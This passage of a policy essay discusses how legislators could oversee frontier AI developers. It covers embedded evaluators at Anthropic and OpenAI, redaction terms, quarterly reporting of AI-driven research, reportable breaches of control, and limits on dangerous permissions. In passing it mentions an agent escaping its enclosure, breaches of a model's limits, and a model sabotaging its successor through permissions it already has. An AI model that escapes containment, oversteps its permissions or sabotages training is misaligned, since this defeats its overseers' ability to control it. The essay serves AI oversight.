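| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Much like an employee's, including internal tools | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the agreed question |
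| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | OpenAI can seek redactions and time to fix problems first |

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero confirms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

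OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo has a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and chooses what to investigate within that run.

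According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it, even a report of a problem, unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least tells readers that something is missing.

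These terms are better than those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post in which METR (2026) described its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, and Mowshowitz thinks the pilots fall short of that promise. So do many safety researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz also considers the role close to contract work for Goodfire, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

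Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and they can order it to change what it does. However, METR publishes its findings, while bank supervisors keep most of theirs secret. A statute could combine these strengths by giving evaluators a right of entry, protecting their right to publish, and leaving orders to a public regulator whose decisions a court can review.

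The mandate would also have to specify who picks the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose among licensed assessors. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to keep standards high, since no developer would want an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But competition could also reward assessors that are quick because they ask few questions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The Commerce Department could avoid this by assigning assessors to developers.

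### Reporting how much research AI does

A reporting duty is the least intrusive way to deal with automated research. Legislators would name a few indicators, and the agency would define them so that all developers measured them the same way. Developers would report the figures every quarter, including for unreleased models, and inspectors would check a sample against the developers' logs. A large change would lead to a review and a report to legislators, who could decide whether the pace of research called for new powers.

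The indicators should mostly measure inputs, such as how much computing goes to experiments that AI systems proposed, because staff surveys are easy to slant and progress has no agreed unit. A second useful figure is how much of the code that trains new models goes into use without a person reading it. This figure would also help a regulator worried about sabotage.

A recent case shows why companies should report their numbers as well as their conclusions. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators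 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

If the 1.97 could be wrong by 10 percent in either direction, the true figure could be from 1.77 to 2.17. Whether a rule that applied only at two took effect would therefore depend on a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. That is narrower than Anthropic's own threshold, which concerns AI capabilities overall. Still, their judgment suggests that outsiders with good access can estimate the speed-up, though the redactions left the public with little means of checking their estimate.

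Courts could easily review a reporting duty by comparing the reported figures with the company's records. Developers could still game the definitions, for example by having an employee approve 500 proposed experiments in one click and then reporting them all as "human-directed". The agency would need to revise its definitions in response to such practices, but not so often that figures from different years couldn't be compared.

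### Triggers that need no harm

Unlike automated research, loss of control involves an event that an investigator can date. A mandate could make any serious breach of a model's limits reportable, as the October guidance on control incidents recommends, even if the breach hurts no one. The company would have to save the logs, tell the regulator within a few days and explain how the breach happened. Inspectors could then examine the system, and repeated or uncontained breaches could justify a temporary order to stop using it.

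The main way to game such a trigger is to give a model few limits to break. If an agent's instructions allow it to use "any available resources", a lawyer can argue that nothing it did was unauthorised. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to write down, before each powerful agent starts work, what it may do.

A company can also avoid having to report breaches by not looking for them. An AI regulator could partly remedy this by treating a company that finds and reports its own incident more leniently than one that an outsider exposes. American pilots have had a similar incentive since the 1970s, because those who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA usually escape a penalty for it. The regulator could also require developers to search old transcripts at regular intervals.

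Legislators would make most of the value judgments themselves by deciding that people should know about escapes even when they are harmless. The agency would still have to judge which breaches were serious, but that judgment matters less when it leads to a report than when it leads to an order to shut a system down.

### Limits on permissions and uses

A mandate can also regulate what a company lets its models do. Legislators would name a few dangerous permissions, such as changing the code that trains a successor, reading the files that hold model weights, or testing hacking skills on a machine connected to the internet. A developer would have to obtain approval before granting one, restrict it to a stated task, log its use, and withdraw it afterwards. Inspectors would check the access settings, which are usually easier to verify than a model's intentions.

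This approach covers the case that a weapons list handles worst, in which a model sabotages its successor using permissions it already has. A regular check of network connections would probably also have caught the mistake behind Anthropic's four break-ins. The approach is weaker against a model that can break out of its enclosure, as OpenAI's agent did, and it does nothing about people who download an open-weight model and give it whatever access they like.

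The rules have to treat AI agents as insiders. Anthropic's old security standard excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope starting in May 2025, because the company thought the few employees able to steal weights added little to the risk. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop such insiders. A legislature that copied a security rule written for outside thieves might overlook AI agents with company accounts. Anthropic's newer plan for monitoring development includes AI systems among the insiders to watch.

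Human approval can easily become a formality. Suppose one engineer has to approve 400 changes proposed by AI agents in an eight-hour day. The time available for each is

8 × 60 × 60 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds

which is enough to check a spelling correction but not a change to a training method. A regulator could limit the number of approvals per reviewer, or slip in some known faults to see how many the reviewers catch.

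Permissions could restrain automated research too. A law could require a person to approve every training run above a certain size, or cap the share of a company's computing that agents may spend on experiments nobody has approved. Auditors could check compliance with either rule without knowing how fast AI was improving. But a cap would slow useful research as well as dangerous research, and might help foreign competitors. Legislators should vote on the size of the cap themselves, because setting it involves the choices that Tucker wanted to keep from unelected officials.

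### Designating the company

After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of financial regulators. The council can place a firm that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if distress at the firm, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the treasury secretary, must agree. The statute lists factors such as size, debt and connections to other firms, but lets the council consider any other risk-related factor. The firm can ask for a hearing and then go to court, and the council must reconsider each designation every year.

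The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. The council's member with insurance expertise voted against designating MetLife, and the company sued. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation because the council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, as its own guidance required, and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The government later dropped its appeal, and by the end of 2018 the council had removed the other three firms' designations.

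Critics considered the council's process opaque and its standards too loose. Defenders reply that regulators cannot calculate the probability of a crisis in advance, and that waiting for proof defeats the purpose. In 2019 the council decided to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress before designating a firm, then dropped both requirements in 2023.

An AI version could designate a developer based on its computing power, its internal models and its reliance on AI for research. This would cover automated research without requiring proof that progress had doubled. It could also include companies that fixed criteria miss. King points out that the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier requires both high revenue and high spending, so a research company with nothing to sell could spend well over $10 billion on development and stay outside that tier.

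The MetLife case suggests that such a designation might fail if a court demanded the probability that a developer would lose control of a model, which the regulator could not supply. Legislators could reduce this problem by stating which findings the agency must make, and by limiting the consequences to inspection, reporting and a safety case, so that designation alone would not stop a developer's work. Firms would also try to escape designation. GE Capital did so by selling much of its business, which arguably made the financial system safer. An AI developer might instead move its research to an affiliate, which would not reduce the risk, so the law should treat affiliated companies as one.

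### A list that expires

Legislators who prefer a closed list can still make it easier to correct by following the model of British drug law. Since 2011, ministers have been able to ban a new drug temporarily after consulting an expert council. The ban takes effect at once but lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 40 sitting days, and it lasts no more than a year. In that time, the experts can study the drug and Parliament can decide whether to ban it permanently.

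A regulator could add an AI hazard in the same way, for instance after a new kind of escape. The American version would need a different procedure, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. Congress could let the agency add a hazard temporarily, with a guaranteed vote before the deadline, and the addition would lapse unless both chambers passed a law to keep it. A court could check whether the agency had met the conditions for adding the hazard, while legislators would decide whether to keep it.

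Letting the whole list expire is riskier. The American programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, and inspectors lost their authority over the plants. AI companies might lobby for a similar lapse, or wait for the deadline before starting a risky project. A compulsory review with a guaranteed vote gives legislators most of the control that an expiry date would, without ending the protection by accident.

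Reviews also have to keep up with the field. Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research about once every five months. At that rate, a definition in a statute reviewed every two years would be four or five versions out of date by the time of its review. The hazards change more slowly, so the statute could name loss of control and automated research as hazards and leave the technical definitions to rules that the agency must update each year.
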